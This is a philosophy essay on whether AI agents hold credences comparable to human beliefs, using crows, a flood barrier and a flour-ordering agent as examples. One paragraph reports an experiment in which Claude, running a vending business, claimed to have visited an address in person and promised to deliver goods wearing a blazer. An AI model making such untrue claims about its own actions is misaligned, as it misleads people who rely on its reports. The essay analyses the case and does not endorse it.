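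Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recounts that researchers have found crows using sticks as tools and solving complex problems. Scrub jays, which belong to the same family, remember what food they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. In 2023, Melissa Johnston, Katharina Brecht and Andreas Nieder reported that two crows learned to associate nine images with chances of a reward from 10% to 90%. Given two images, the crows usually chose the one with the better odds. Like the rats that waited for water, they may have been tracking how much reward to expect rather than how likely it was. But a state that changes with evidence, lasts and guides choices according to what the bird wants already plays much of the role of a credence.

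Someone who requires a full match to human psychology has to deny that the crow has credences, which Block would call chauvinism. Polger and Shapiro require "an overall psychological theory", which could be general enough to cover birds. The crow would probably meet Goldstein and Levinstein's two requirements for belief. On Shevlin's view it would be a good example on most dimensions, though its beliefs would cover a narrower range of subjects than ours. Keeling and colleagues explicitly allow that animals' beliefs may not be exactly equivalent to ours. Anyone who agrees that the crow has credences of the human kind accepts that a partial match can be enough, and so needs some reason other than an incomplete match to say that a machine has only schmedences.

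Forecasters often run a simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, the program reports an 80% chance of rain. This figure responds to evidence and may be more accurate than anyone's guess, but the program doesn't act on it. Suppose engineers connect the program to a flood barrier that costs 20,000 to close and prevents 100,000 of damage if there is a flood. They set it to close the barrier when the probability of a flood is above 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2. The program's output now depends on both a probability and what is at stake.

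A holist would still say that the barrier has no credences, because it has a single rule in place of desires and cannot look for more evidence or find another way to protect the town. Goldstein and Levinstein's test gives the same result if the engineers' rule explains everything the barrier does, since we then don't need to mention goals. Shevlin takes a similar view of a chess computer. We can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett counted this as belief and desire. Shevlin replies that its "beliefs" are confined to chess, and that any kind that included both its states and ours would be too broad to explain much. Keeling and colleagues start from systems that converse coherently on many topics, so they give us no reason to attribute a mind to the barrier. The program's 0.8 is a good example of a schmedence. It explains why the barrier closes,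 but very little of what psychologists know about confident people applies to it.

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to order its flour. The agent reads that lorry drivers may strike, and estimates a 70% chance that the next delivery will be late. Buying from a second supplier costs an extra 30 and running out of flour would cost 200, so the agent should buy if the chance of running out is above 30 / 200 = 0.15. If the agent's estimate works as a credence, it should also lead the agent to warn the baker and look for news of the strike. If the drivers call the strike off, the estimate and all of these behaviours should change together.

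If the agent writes "delivery probably late" in its notes and starts a new session the next day, the note preserves a rough judgment but loses the difference between 70% and 90%. Some philosophers would also deny that a note can be part of a mental state. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that it can, using the example of a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If they are right, the agent's credence could be realised partly in the network and partly in a file.

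A holist will also ask whether the agent's states cohere. Shevlin describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. The model managed the accounts very poorly, claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A person who believed these things would have memories of the visit and clothes in a wardrobe, but nothing in the model's abilities corresponded to its claims. This is evidence against taking that system's reports at face value, although later agents may do better. It is weaker evidence that the system had no beliefs at all, because people can also have beliefs that don't cohere. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a family member, but they often fail to integrate this idea with their other beliefs, and they have ordinary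 beliefs about other things.

Polger and Shapiro's verdict on the language models of 2024 does not settle the case of the agent, because tools and notes supply some of what a bare model lacks. They would ask whether the whole system now satisfies a psychological theory. Goldstein and Levinstein would ask whether the agent keeps pursuing the baker's goal when circumstances change or a supplier sends an email meant to distract it. Shevlin would attribute limited beliefs and desires to the agent if these don't require consciousness or a stronger kind of aboutness, two questions he sets aside. Keeling and colleagues would attribute such states by default and withdraw the attribution if a better explanation turned up.

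None of these views implies that the agent's 70% is a credence of the human kind. To show that it is, researchers would have to find a single state behind the agent's warning, search and purchase, and show that this state changes with the evidence and that the agent's choices change with the stakes. Those findings would explain why the agent bought more flour, even though it lacks hunger and fear. Explanations that depend on such feelings, such as why a frightened hiker overestimates the risk of a snakebite, would not carry over, so psychologists could apply only some of what they know about human confidence to the agent.
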